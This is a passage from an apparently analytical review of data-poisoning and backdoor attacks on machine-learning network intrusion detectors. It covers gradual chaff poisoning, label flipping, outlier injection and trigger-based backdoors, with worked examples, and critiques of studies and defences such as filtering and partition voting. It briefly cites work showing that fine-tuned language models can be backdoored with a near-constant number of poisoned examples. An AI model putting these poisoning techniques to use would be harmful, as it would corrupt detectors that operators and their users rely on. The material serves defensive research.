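Their experiments tested evasion by Android malware, not poisoning of network data, but they show that these constraints don't make attacks impossible. Using a dataset of 170,000 apps, they automatically generated, usually within minutes, working malicious apps that evaded a well-known classifier.

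Experiments that edit features directly, such as those by Spelter and Nowroozi and their colleagues, therefore apply mainly to insiders and people who distribute altered datasets. They may overstate the danger from an attacker who can only send packets, because they include rows that no real traffic could produce. They may also understate it if they allow only small edits, since a flow can change a great deal and still deliver its attack. The best test is to alter the packets, run the flow tool again and train on the resulting rows.

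### Gradual poisoning of detectors that keep learning

Networks change, so many detectors retrain regularly on recent traffic. This gives an attacker repeated chances to shift what the detector treats as normal. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this in *ANTIDOTE*, using data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites.

The detector measured the traffic on every link at five-minute intervals. It used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in how the links' traffic rises and falls together. It then split each new measurement y into a part that fitted those patterns and a remainder y_a, and raised an alarm when ‖y_a‖² exceeded a threshold. The attacker wanted to send a flood along one path through the network. For a week beforehand, they added irregular extra traffic, or "chaff", along the same path. The retrained detector treated large swings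 on that path as normal.

In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker starts with a little chaff and adds more every week. The detector discards any traffic it flags before retraining, but it trains on the chaff it misses, so it accepts more the following week.

| Poisoning before the flood | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.67% |
| One week, 10% more traffic on the path | 28% |
| One week, about 18% more traffic | 50% |
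| Three weeks, growing 5% a week | 50% |
| Three weeks, growing 15% a week | over 70% |

These attackers could see only the traffic on the link where their chaff entered. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, could raise the miss rate to 38% by adding 10% more traffic, but Rubinstein and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic.

Three weeks of 5% growth compound to nearly 16%, so a gradual attacker adds almost as much traffic as one who does it all in a week, without making any single week stand out. With weekly growth of 5% or less, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff.

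The multi-week results come from simulated traffic whose overall pattern stayed the same each week. Traffic in the real six-month recording changed so much that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that stable traffic should be the easy case for the detector, which makes its failure there more telling. The simulation does not show how well slow poisoning would work on a network whose normal traffic is also changing.

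Kloft and Laskov analysed a simpler detector that can be worked out by hand. It keeps the average c of recent records and accepts a new record x if it lies within a distance r of c. It then updates the average:

c_new = c + (x − c)/n

Here n is the number of records that the average represents. An accepted record can move the centre by at most r/n. If n is fixed at 1,000, an attacker who supplies all the new records can move the centre by 5r with 5,000 of them. If the detector instead gives equal weight to every past record, n grows from 1,000 and the same shift takes about 1,000 × (e⁵ − 1), or 147,000, records. But such a detector also adapts very slowly to legitimate changes.

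Other people's traffic pulls the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the records and the detector accepts all legitimate ones, the two forces balance on average at a distance D from the original centre:

D = νr/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.05r, however long they wait, while one who controls 50% can move it by r. In practice, a centre that has moved starts to reject legitimate records, which weakens their pull on it but causes false alarms. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a limit on the false alarm rate, and find that limiting either this rate or the attacker's share of the traffic can block the attack.

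These results depend on the type of detector. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) poisoned neural networks that monitor industrial equipment and retrain as they run, but judged them more robust than models in other fields.

### The October 2026 study of online learning

Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, tested two attacks on models that update continuously as labelled traffic arrives from internet-of-things devices. AutoML here means automatically preparing data and selecting models. They used one dataset, IoTID20, and five learners based on decision trees. One attack changed the labels of randomly chosen training records to a different class. The other kept the labels but shifted every feature of the chosen records by a random amount, up to 10% of that feature's range.

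The study poisoned between 0 and 100% of the training records and reports three of its six levels in detail. These are the F1 scores without any defence:

| Learner | No poisoning | 40% labels flipped | 100% labels flipped | 40% noise | 100% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.922 | 0.914 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.914 | 0.915 |
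| Adaptive random forest | 0.914 | 0.860 | 0.006 | 0.980 | 0.915 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0.911 | 0.259 | 0.006 | 0.709 | 0.937 |
| Streaming random patches | 0.911 | 0.391 | 0.049 | 0.913 | 0.937 |

(The first column comes from the label-flipping runs; two learners had slightly different clean scores in the noise runs.)

Flipping 40% of the labels did not change the two Hoeffding trees' scores, probably because the trees had learned only to give every record the more common label. On clean data, both had an accuracy of 94.2% and a precision of 0.888. A program that always gave the more common label would get the same scores if that label covered 94.2% of the test data. Assuming two classes, flipping 40% of the labels at random reduces that label's share of the training data to about 59%. It is still the majority, so the program's answer would not change. Flipping every label makes the rare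 label the common one, so the program's accuracy would fall to 5.8%, as the trees' accuracy did in the study.

The defence added a second copy of each training batch, altered by the same attack method. Streaming random patches then had an F1 of 0.904 with every label flipped but only 0.124 with no attack, so the defence is not usable. With two classes, flipping a label twice restores the correct one, so the extra copy may have repaired fully poisoned data and corrupted clean data.

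Nwokoye and colleagues also ran programs that raise an alarm when a model's error pattern changes. In the label-flipping tests, none of the alarms coincided with a poisoned record. This is puzzling because the programs still raised alarms when every training record was poisoned. The alarms may have come from a separate stream of unpoisoned test records. The most sensitive program raised 13 alarms for the basic Hoeffding tree both with clean data and with 40% of labels flipped, so an alarm did not indicate poisoning.

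The paper's abstract describes the threat of attackers who gradually add harmful records, but in the experiments the poisoning rate is fixed for each run and the attacker can change stored labels or feature values. The paper describes 40% poisoning as "mild" and a plausible scenario. That rate might be plausible for an insider, but hardly for someone who can only send traffic.

### How many participants can an attacker control?

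Researchers studying federated learning also disagree about what share of clients an attacker could realistically control. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) report that earlier work on attacks meant to lower overall accuracy assumed that 20 to 50% of clients were malicious. For services running on large numbers of devices, they consider at most 0.1% realistic if the attacker can only alter training data, and at most 0.01% if the attacker controls the model updates. Nowroozi and colleagues' single poisoned client would be 10% of a ten-client federation.

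They argue mainly that the attack would cost too much. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of clients. At their estimate of $25 per device, buying that many would cost more than $6 billion. A network of hijacked phones would be cheaper, but its owner would also need engineers to keep up with changes in the app, and could make money more directly through fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach that many clients would probably control the server too, and so wouldn't need to poison individual clients.

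At the shares of malicious clients described in the paper as realistic, data poisoning reduced accuracy by 2 percentage points or less on three benchmarks, even with plain averaging of the updates. Manipulated updates from 0.01% of clients did more damage, reducing accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 73.4%. This drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of plain averaging as highly robust. Simple limits on each client's influence removed most of the effect.

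The case is weaker for intrusion detection. The experiments used images and shopping records, and the paper excludes targeted attacks and backdoors, which would be more useful to an intruder than a general loss of accuracy. Its proposed limits come from surveys and conversations with experts rather than from counts of compromised devices. Cameras or routers from one manufacturer often run the same software, so a single flaw could expose many clients.

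The size of the federation matters even more. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that federations of organisations have between 2 and 100 members, so one compromised member makes up between 1 and 50% of the federation. They consider manipulated updates unlikely in such federations because members have contracts and professionally maintained systems, and they found data poisoning ineffective. But organisations that pool their data to detect intruders do so because they expect some intruders to get in. An experiment with one malicious client out of ten is therefore reasonable for a group of ten companies or hospitals, while one with 40% malicious clients would require the attacker to compromise four of them.

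### No documented case in a working detector

None of these studies documents a real attacker poisoning an intrusion detector in use. Their evidence comes from experiments, simulations and mathematical analysis. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2011 that attackers frequently try to break the assumptions behind learning systems. But most of the known attacks they describe on working spam filters disguised new messages and did not tamper with the training data.

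The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that poisoning is rare, because victims may not recognise it. An operator who finds a missed attack can't easily tell whether poisoning caused it without a clean copy of the detector for comparison. Shejwalkar and colleagues similarly argue that a company whose poisoned model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%.

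## Flipped labels and corrupted features in centrally trained detectors

Most poisoning experiments use the simplest setup, in which one organisation trains one model on one collection of traffic and an attacker has changed part of that collection. The usual attack is label flipping, and the harm depends on which labels the attacker flips as well as how many. Some of the large performance losses in the literature probably come from wrong labels in the test data and occur even though the detector is almost unharmed.

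### How flipped labels move the boundary

Imagine a detector with two features, packet rate a and connection count b, both in rescaled units. Benign flows average 2 on each feature and attacks average 6. Both classes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 on each feature, and they are equally common. The probability that a flow is an attack is then

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b − 8))

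With the threshold at 0.5, the detector raises an alarm when a + b is above 8. On a chart of the two features, this boundary is a straight line. Because the classes overlap, the detector misses 7.9% of attacks and flags 7.9% of benign flows.

If an attacker flips a share f of the labels in both classes at random, a model that learns the proportion of attack labels at every point will give a flow the score f + (1 − 2f)p instead of p. As long as f is below one half, this score crosses 0.5 exactly where p does, so the boundary stays at 8. But the scores move closer to 0.5. With f = 0.2, no flow can score above 0.8, and an operator who had set the threshold at 0.9 would get no alarms.

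The boundary does move if the attacker relabels a share f of the attacks as benign and leaves the benign flows alone. The score becomes (1 − f)p, which puts the boundary at a + b = 8 + ln(1/(1 − 2f)):

| Attacks relabelled benign | Boundary | Attacks missed | Benign flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 8.5 | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| 40% | 9.6 | 19.9% | 2.4% |
| 45% | 10.3 | 27.4% | 1.3% |
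| 49% | 11.9 | 48.8% | 0.3% |
| 50% | none | 100% | 0% |

The damage grows slowly at first and then very quickly, because at 50% the attack label is no longer the more common one anywhere. False alarms fall as the damage grows, so an operator may think the detector has improved.

An attacker who can choose individual records needs fewer flips. In this example, 16% of attacks have a + b between 8 and 10. Relabelling only those moves the boundary to 10 and raises the miss rate to 24%, which is worse than flipping 40% at random. Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*, test both random flips and flips chosen by distance, and argue that the chosen flips are more realistic because they target the most influential records.

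### Scattered flips and tree ensembles

A fully grown decision tree can give a single mislabelled record its own branch and repeat the wrong label. A random forest grows each tree on a different portion of the data, so its prediction is roughly a majority vote among a flow's closest neighbours, and scattered wrong labels rarely form a majority. But if an attacker has flipped the labels of 60% of one attack class, the majority among 25 neighbours from that class is wrong 85% of the time, and using more neighbours raises the error rate.

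Logistic regression fits the same few weights to all records instead of taking a vote among nearby ones. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped 5, 10 and 20% of the labels in two image collections and measured performance on clean test data. On handwritten digits, logistic regression lost 7.1 percentage points of accuracy with 20% of labels flipped. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points.

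Neural networks vary more, because how much a network memorises depends on its size, the amount of data and how long training lasts. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that deep networks do not inherently distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones and can overfit to both.

Random forests do not always have the advantage. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) sorted 8,054 malicious programs into seven families and flipped between 10 and 100% of the labels in each. The random forest was the least robust of their models, and its accuracy fell almost in a straight line until about 60% of labels were wrong. The accuracy of a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, hardly changed over the same range, and a small neural network did slightly better. One possible reason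 is that the malware collection is small and varied, so a program has few close neighbours to offset a wrong label, whereas flow datasets contain thousands of near-copies.

A model can tolerate having more than 50% of its training labels flipped when there are more than two classes. With seven classes and 60% of labels flipped evenly to the others, 40% of a family's programs keep the right label and each wrong label covers only 10%. With the 15 labels of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the right label remains the most common until 93% of labels are flipped this way.

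With two classes, the majority of correct labels over flipped ones becomes small well before the flip rate reaches 50%. This may partly explain why flipping 40% of labels badly damaged two of the tree ensembles tested by Nwokoye and colleagues, although it cannot explain an accuracy as low as 19.1%.

### Flips aimed at one attack type

The overall poisoning rate is a poor measure of how much damage a targeted attack can do. One percent of the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 tables is 162,329 flows. Flipping that many labels at random across all classes would hardly affect a random forest. But the infiltration class has only 161,934 flows, so the same number of flips could relabel all of them as benign, which would train the detector to treat infiltration as normal traffic.

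*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which tested an acoustic vehicle classifier, notes that misclassifying one class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data. Trucks made up about 3% of its training data. Changing 48 truck labels to "car", or 0.5% of all labels, made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

About five in six trucks kept their correct label, so the two-feature example would suggest a less extreme result than this one. It is also strange that accuracy did not fall by nearly 3 points. The clean model may already have confused many trucks with a third kind of vehicle, which would have made the class easy to disrupt.

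*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes a small classifier designed for a quantum computer and trained on network data, with some of its 1,134 training attacks relabelled as benign. With 56 or 113 flips (5 and 10%), the model still caught every attack in the test set. With 170 flips (15%), it missed 38.7% of them and raised fewer false alarms. These changes are in the same direction as those in the table above, but the sharp drop in detection came at a much lower flip rate. Even on clean data, the model's accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, so the exact threshold may not mean much.

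### Outliers and imitations

An attacker can also corrupt the features. Outlier injection adds records with extreme values or puts such values into existing records. Suppose a simple detector uses two features, a and b, and assigns each flow to the class whose average is closer. Its 100 benign training flows average 2 on both features, and the attacks average 6. Adding five records labeled "benign" with the value 50 on each feature raises the benign average to 4.3. This moves the boundary from a + b = 8 to a + b = 10.3, and the detector misses 27% of attacks.

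Outliers do less harm to a decision tree, because it only compares values with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 4, values of 50 and 5,000 have the same effect. Outliers can damage other models indirectly through rescaling. A few huge values inflate the standard deviation, so dividing by it squeezes all ordinary flows into a narrow range.

In imitation poisoning, also called feature impersonation, the attacker alters attack records in the training data so that they resemble benign traffic. If the altered records keep their attack label, the model learns to associate some ordinary traffic with attacks and may raise false alarms. If they are labelled benign, the model learns to classify traffic that lies between the two classes as benign. In *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS*, Mohammadian, Habibi Lashkari and Ghorbani describe a 2019 experiment in which Apruzzese and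 colleagues slightly changed the duration, byte counts and packet counts of botnet flows and relabelled them as benign. The performance of three kinds of model fell significantly.

### Four corruptions on three datasets

*Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection* compares these attacks on the same models. The team trained random forest, gradient boosting, logistic regression and deep neural network models on CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from devices infected with two botnets. They then corrupted each dataset in four ways and retrained the models.

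On clean Edge-IIoTset data, the neural network and both tree models had accuracy, precision and recall near or above 99%. Logistic regression did worse than the tree models on the other two datasets, with an accuracy of 83.9% on CICIoT2023 and 90.3% on N-BaIoT. The poisoned results appear only in charts, which the paper summarises as follows:

| Corruption | Logistic regression and neural network | Random forest and gradient boosting |
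|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | largest losses, with accuracy down by up to 40% | more stable, but still notable losses |
| Outlier injection | large losses of precision and recall on CICIoT2023 | high scores on Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT |
| Imitation of benign traffic | sharp losses on CICIoT2023, little effect on the others | more resilient |
| Synthetic outliers (invented abnormal records) | moderate loss for logistic regression on CICIoT2023; neural network largely stable | largely stable |

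The ranking of the models agrees with the image experiments and with the argument about averaging. The size of the losses is much harder to interpret, because the paper does not report the poisoning rate. A 40% loss would be alarming if the attacker had changed 2% of the labels, but unremarkable if the attacker had changed half. The paper also does not report how the flips were spread over the classes, or whether "40%" means percentage points or a share of the original accuracy.

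The CICIoT2023 file had 1,048,575 rows, the same number as the truncated CSE-CIC-IDS2018 tables, so it may be incomplete too. For Edge-IIoTset, the team lists all 2,219,201 records of the large file and 63 columns, which suggests that they skipped the recommended cleaning and kept the columns that identify the attacker. If the models used those columns, altering a few traffic features would have little effect, which may be why imitation poisoning did so little harm on this dataset.

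### When the test labels are wrong too

Researchers should split the data first and then poison only the training part. If they flip labels before the split, the test set will also contain flipped labels, and even a perfect detector will score lower.

Suppose a researcher flips 20% of all labels and then sets aside 10,000 flows for testing. About 2,000 of those flows have the wrong label. A detector that identifies every flow correctly agrees with only 8,000 labels, so its measured accuracy is 80%, or 1 minus the flip rate. In general, a binary detector with true accuracy A and a share f of flipped test labels has

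measured accuracy = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)f

Recall can fall much further. If 100 of the 10,000 flows are attacks and the flip rate is 10%, 90 attacks keep their label and 990 benign flows are mislabeled as attacks. The perfect detector flags only 90 of the 1,080 flows labeled as attacks, so its measured recall is 8.3%.

*Robustness Analysis* does not rule out this flaw. The paper describes poisoning each dataset and then retraining the models on it, and never mentions a clean test set. If 40% of the test labels were flipped, a perfect detector would lose 40 points even if poisoning had not harmed its training. Wrong test labels would lower the scores of all accurate models by about the same amount, though, so the extra losses of logistic regression and the neural network probably reflect real differences in training.

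The evidence of the flaw is stronger in the 2023 study by Mohammadian and colleagues, which reports results by poisoning rate on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, flipped the same share of every class to some other label, and repeated each test ten times. These are their results for data with 20% attacks and 80% benign flows:

| Labels flipped | Reported accuracy | Perfect detector with flipped test labels | Reported accuracy ÷ (1 − flip rate) |
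|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.7% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 20% | 78.9% | 80% | 98.6% |
| 30% | 69.0% | 70% | 98.6% |
| 40% | 59.0% | 60% | 98.3% |
| 50% | 48.9% | 50% | 97.8% |
| 60% | 39.2% | 40% | 98.1% |
| 70% | 29.4% | 30% | 98.0% |

The paper describes the attack as changing training labels and concludes that it severely affects the detector. But the reported accuracy stays just below what a perfect detector would score if the test labels were flipped too. The last column estimates the accuracy on the true labels in that case, and it barely changes. The flips may therefore have had almost no effect on the network, which is plausible because the correct label would still have been the most common one in each class.

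Memorisation is unlikely to explain these numbers. A model that had memorised the wrong training labels could produce similar ones by repeating those labels on near-copies in the test set, but this network has only about 89,000 weights, and a 10% flip rate on a dataset of this size changes roughly a million labels. Accuracy at the highest flip rate also stayed between 29.0 and 29.4% when the share of attacks was varied from 20 to 80%, which wrong test labels would explain too.

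Bhargava and Stamp describe the flipped labels as being in the test set in one part of their paper and in the training data in another. They must have tested on correct labels, because their support vector machine stayed close to its clean accuracy of about 96% with 60% of labels flipped. If those flips had been in the test set, no model could have scored much above 40%.

### A 1% rate that means two-thirds of the data

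Papers also define the poisoning rate differently. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, studied a detector that learns new attacks in four stages. A network trained only on the newest attacks tends to forget the old ones, so the detector keeps a small replay buffer of earlier flows and trains on it again at each stage. The team flipped labels in this buffer and report that accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 fell from 99.95% to 0.53% at a poisoning rate of 1%.

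The 1% refers to the share of earlier training flows held in the store, where the attacker flipped every label. In the last stage, the store would have contained about 6,800 flows and the new training data only 3,545. So about 66% of the records in that stage had wrong labels, including every example of benign traffic. The attack had almost the same effect on accuracy as removing the store, which left the detector at 0.52%.

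The result still shows that a small store of trusted examples needs protection, because each flipped label influences every later update. It is not evidence that flipping 1% of labels would make an ordinary detector useless. The team also tested the attack only with new benign traffic that appears in the first stage and never again, a worst case that would not occur on a working network.

### Filtering records and checking labels

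The obvious defence is to remove suspicious records before training. A neighbour filter discards or relabels a record if most of the records with the most similar features have a different label. Bhargava and Stamp describe one such filter by Paudice and colleagues. A loss filter trains a first model and discards the records on which that model's error is largest.

Both methods work best against scattered flips, which random forests often tolerate anyway. The methods can fail completely if an attacker relabels a whole group. If every infiltration flow is labelled benign, each one's neighbours are mostly other infiltration flows with the same wrong label, so the labels look consistent.

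Filters also discard genuine rare attacks. Only 87 of the 16.2 million flows in the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 tables are SQL injection, and many of their nearest neighbours may be ordinary web requests. Flood's similarity check, which works much like a neighbour filter, flagged 21% of SQL injection flows and 65% of infiltration flows. These included real attacks that resemble normal traffic, which are the most important examples for training a detector. A loss filter has the same weakness because a model makes its largest errors on classes with few training examples. Removing the 1% of flows with the highest loss could delete all 928 web attacks, along with more than 161,000 other flows.

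*FortiNIDS* (Alajaji, 2025) tested a different filter, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI). It trains a model with and without a candidate record and rejects the record if including it lowers the validation score by more than a set amount, here 1%. The experiment used 37,000 records from CIC-DDoS2019, with 30% of the benign ones relabelled as attacks. The relabelling lowered a random forest's accuracy from 99.5% to 91.8%, and RONI raised it to 96.8%. Extra training on deliberately altered examples did not help the forest, because those examples repeated the wrong labels.

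RONI did less well than this extra training against random changes to features, because the poisoned records blended in with normal variation. Alajaji also warns that it may reject legitimate records. RONI's exact benefit is uncertain because the figures differ between sections, with the forest's false positive rate after label poisoning given as "above 20%" in one place and 71.8% in another. It is also unclear how the filter worked in practice. One record among 29,600 would almost never change a score by a full percentage point, so the program presumably tested records in groups. RONI also needs validation data with correct labels, or it may reject correctly labelled records because they conflict with poisoned ones.

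Manual checks avoid some of these problems when many labels are flipped. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a random check of 50 records has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. But if an attacker has relabelled only the 928 web attacks as benign, an auditor would have to check about 44,000 benign records for a 95% chance of finding at least one. That assumes the auditor can recognise a web attack from a flow record, which contains none of the request's text.

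### Voting over separate models

Partition voting limits the effect of each training record, since some may be bad. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), a hash of each record decides which of k separate parts of the training data it goes into. A separate model learns from each part, and the models vote on every new input. To defend against label flipping, the hash must leave out the label, so that changing the label cannot move the record to another part.

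One flipped label can then affect only one model, and so only one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380 that a flow is an attack. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two, so the number of flips that cannot change the answer is at least

(620 − 380 − 1)/2 = 119, rounded down.

After 119 flips, the vote is still 501 to 499 in the worst case. This holds whichever labels the attacker flips, and no filter discussed above offers such a guarantee. The guarantee applies to one input at a time, so a flow with a closer vote tolerates fewer flips. It also ensures only that the original answer stays the same, and that answer may already have been wrong.

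The paper's version for label flips could guarantee predictions for at least half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, against more than 300 flips. Its basic method, which covers attackers who can add or delete whole records, guaranteed predictions for half of the images against only nine changes. Both numbers are lower limits, since a model may keep its vote after several of its training labels change. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead presents a method for calculating the true number of flips that a prediction can withstand.

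On network data, these guarantees would be very small. The 119 labels in the example are 0.0007% of the original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 tables. To guarantee an answer against flips of 1% of the labels, an operator would need about 325,000 models that all agreed, each trained on only 50 flows. Records with identical features go into the same part, so an attacker who sends 10,000 exact copies of one flow can change only one vote, but copies with small differences would spread over many parts.

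Rare attacks are a problem here too. If the 87 SQL injection flows are split among 1,000 parts, at least 913 models train on none of them and cannot vote for that class. Fewer, larger parts would give each model more examples but weaken the guarantee. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that partition voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

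## Backdoors that leave ordinary test scores unchanged

A backdoored detector works normally except on flows that contain the trigger, so a backdoor is harder to notice than flipped labels. Flipped labels usually make a detector worse at catching ordinary attacks, and an operator can measure that damage with correctly labelled test data. In one experiment on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a few hundred poisoned flows among millions were probably enough to plant a backdoor.

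### How one model learns two rules

Take the detector from the previous section, which has two features, a and b, and raises an alarm when a + b is above 8. Suppose it also has a third feature, t, which is 0 in all benign traffic and all ordinary attacks. An attacker adds some attack flows with t = 1 to the training data and labels them benign. The trained model gives each flow the score

p = 1/(1 + e^−(a + b − 8 − wt))

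Training can fit the poisoned records by making w large. This doesn't change the scores of flows without the trigger, because t is 0 for those flows and so wt is also 0. With w = 20, an average attack (a + b = 12) scores 0.98 without the trigger and about 0.0000001 with it.

If no flow in the test set contains the trigger (t = 0), the poisoned model gives the same answers as a clean one, however large the test set is. If the attacker poisons the data before it is split into training and test sets, some triggered flows end up in the test set with the attacker's labels. The model predicts those labels, so its measured accuracy rises slightly.

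Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, call this "learning two classifiers in one". They define a model type's memorization capacity as the number of separate groups of unusual inputs it could label in any way without changing its answers on normal data. If the capacity is zero, this kind of backdoor is impossible. Flow data leaves plenty of room for such a backdoor. The original CSE-CIC-IDS2018 tables even have several columns that contain only zeros, where any other value would be unusual. Deleting those columns helps a little, but the remaining features can still take values, or combinations of values, that normal traffic never produces.

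In the linear models that Manoj and Blum analyse, the number of poisoned records an attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports a similar result for fine-tuned language models. Using 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave an attack success rate (ASR, the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label) above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest, so a low poisoning rate may only mean that the dataset is large.

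Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated that the change in clean accuracy for a model with a single artificial neuron shrinks with the square of the poisoned share, so a tenth as much poison has about a hundredth of the effect. They also calculated that with a hundredth as many poisoned records, the trigger must be ten times as strong for a linear model, but only about three times as strong for a model that learns its own features. In their experiments on images, networks that learned features also needed weaker triggers than networks that did not.

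### Altered labels and clean labels

The attacker in the example had to relabel attacks as benign. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to traffic that is already benign and keeps its correct label. The model can still learn that the trigger means "benign", and anyone who checks the labels will find no errors.

Clean-label poison is usually weaker. Suppose the example model has learned to separate ordinary attacks from benign traffic, but w is still 0. Each poisoned record then raises w in proportion to the record's current score. For records with average features, that score is 0.98 for a relabelled attack but only 0.02 for a benign flow, because the model already classifies the benign flow correctly from its other features. The relabelled attack therefore raises w about 55 times as much.

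*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* avoided this problem by using features that matter to the detector and adding real connections like those malicious software makes. The poisoned benign records then looked partly hostile, so the detector had to learn an exception for them. On the CTU-13 botnet data, the attack success rate against gradient boosting reached 0.7 with 0.1% of records poisoned and 0.95 with 1%. A standard anomaly detector trained on clean data could not pick out the poisoned records, with an F1 below 0.02.

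The attack's success depended heavily on the detector's inputs. When another network first compressed the traffic into learned features, the ASR was only 0.07 at 1% poisoning and 0.63 at 10%. The attack also worked on the botnet traffic in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. On that traffic and in two tests on recognising applications, F1 on clean data changed by 0.002 to 0.046.

One of the study's results is weak evidence of a backdoor. The most realistic-looking trigger, generated by a statistical model, had an attack success rate above 0.7 against the neural network. But this trigger often fools the network without any poisoning, as several of the same researchers point out in a follow-up, *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024).

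The follow-up also tests a defence. Clean-label poison must be somewhere among the records labelled benign, so the defender groups those records by the four features, out of about 1,100, that best separate the two classes. The largest group is probably clean. The defender trains a model on that group and the attack records, adds the other groups that the model fits best, and retrains. After accepting 80% of the groups, the defender either discards the rest or overwrites their most important features with values from accepted records. These are the results for gradient boosting on CTU-13:

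| Records poisoned | ASR, no defence | ASR, groups discarded | F1, groups discarded | ASR, features overwritten | F1, features overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.7% | 0.0% | 85.9% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| 0.5% | 85.8% | 6.5% | 94.8% | 11.0% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 88.5% | 0.2% | 95.4% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| 2% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 9.3% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 95.3% |

The earlier study's clean model had an F1 of 95.9%, so discarding groups could lower F1 by about 10 points. Overwriting features let more triggered attacks through, but its effect on ordinary detection varied less.

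*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the vast majority tested only against attacks that alter training labels.

### A few hundred flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018

Spelter and colleagues planted backdoors in a neural network, and its accuracy on clean data stayed at about 0.97 after poisoning. The network had five hidden layers of 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32 units. They used 80% of the flows for training and 20% for testing, with the same class proportions in each. They concentrated on four large attack classes (botnet traffic, password guessing, denial of service and distributed denial of service).

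Even before poisoning, the network often confused password guessing with denial of service. Spelter and colleagues suggest that the two classes have overlapping features. The cause may be the faulty FTP and SlowHTTPTest traffic described earlier. The FTP flows make up about half of the password-guessing flows in the original tables.

The next table shows how often password-guessing attacks containing the trigger got past the detector. The paper doesn't report the training-set size, so the flow counts are based on an assumed 80% of the original tables, or about 13 million flows.

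| Training data poisoned | Approximate number of flows | ASR | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 130 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.002% | 260 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| 0.005% | 650 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.01% | 1,300 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.05% | 6,500 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

(The paper heads the first column "Poisoning Ratio" but treats the values as percentages in its text. If they were ratios, the flow counts would be 100 times larger.)

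The paper's headline claim is that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough for a highly effective backdoor. But at that rate, only 28% of triggered password-guessing attacks were labeled benign, and the attack success rate reached 1.00 only with five times as much poison. The claim fits some of the other results better. Averaged over the four attack classes, triggers in timing features came close to the maximum attack success rate at very low poisoning rates, while triggers in packet-rate features generally needed more poison.

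Spelter and colleagues also found that changing two features together made backdoors much more effective, even when each feature was weak alone. The gain isn't obvious in every case. For password guessing at 0.002%, one pair had an average ASR of 0.8, about the same as the 0.79 in the table.

Even 650 flows is very few for a backdoor that always works. The lowest rate in the clean-label experiments, 0.1%, would be about 13,000 flows in a training set of this size. The two studies are hard to compare, though, because Spelter and colleagues could set features directly to exact values, while the clean-label attack had to add whole connections. Spelter and colleagues also do not specify whether their poisoned flows were relabelled attacks or correctly labelled benign flows, but the very low rates suggest relabelled attacks.

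### Searching for the trigger

Since clean accuracy reveals nothing, Spelter and colleagues look for the trigger itself. They take a sample of attack flows and change one feature at a time, leaving the others alone. For each feature, they look for the smallest change that makes the model label at least a chosen share of the attacks benign, for example 80%. They try three kinds of change:

- adding the same amount to every flow's value;
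- replacing every value with the same number;
- replacing the values with ones drawn from benign traffic.

The trigger search covers one feature at a time because flow features differ so much in scale and meaning that searching them all together is unstable. This makes the search practical, but it can miss a trigger that works only when several features change at once.

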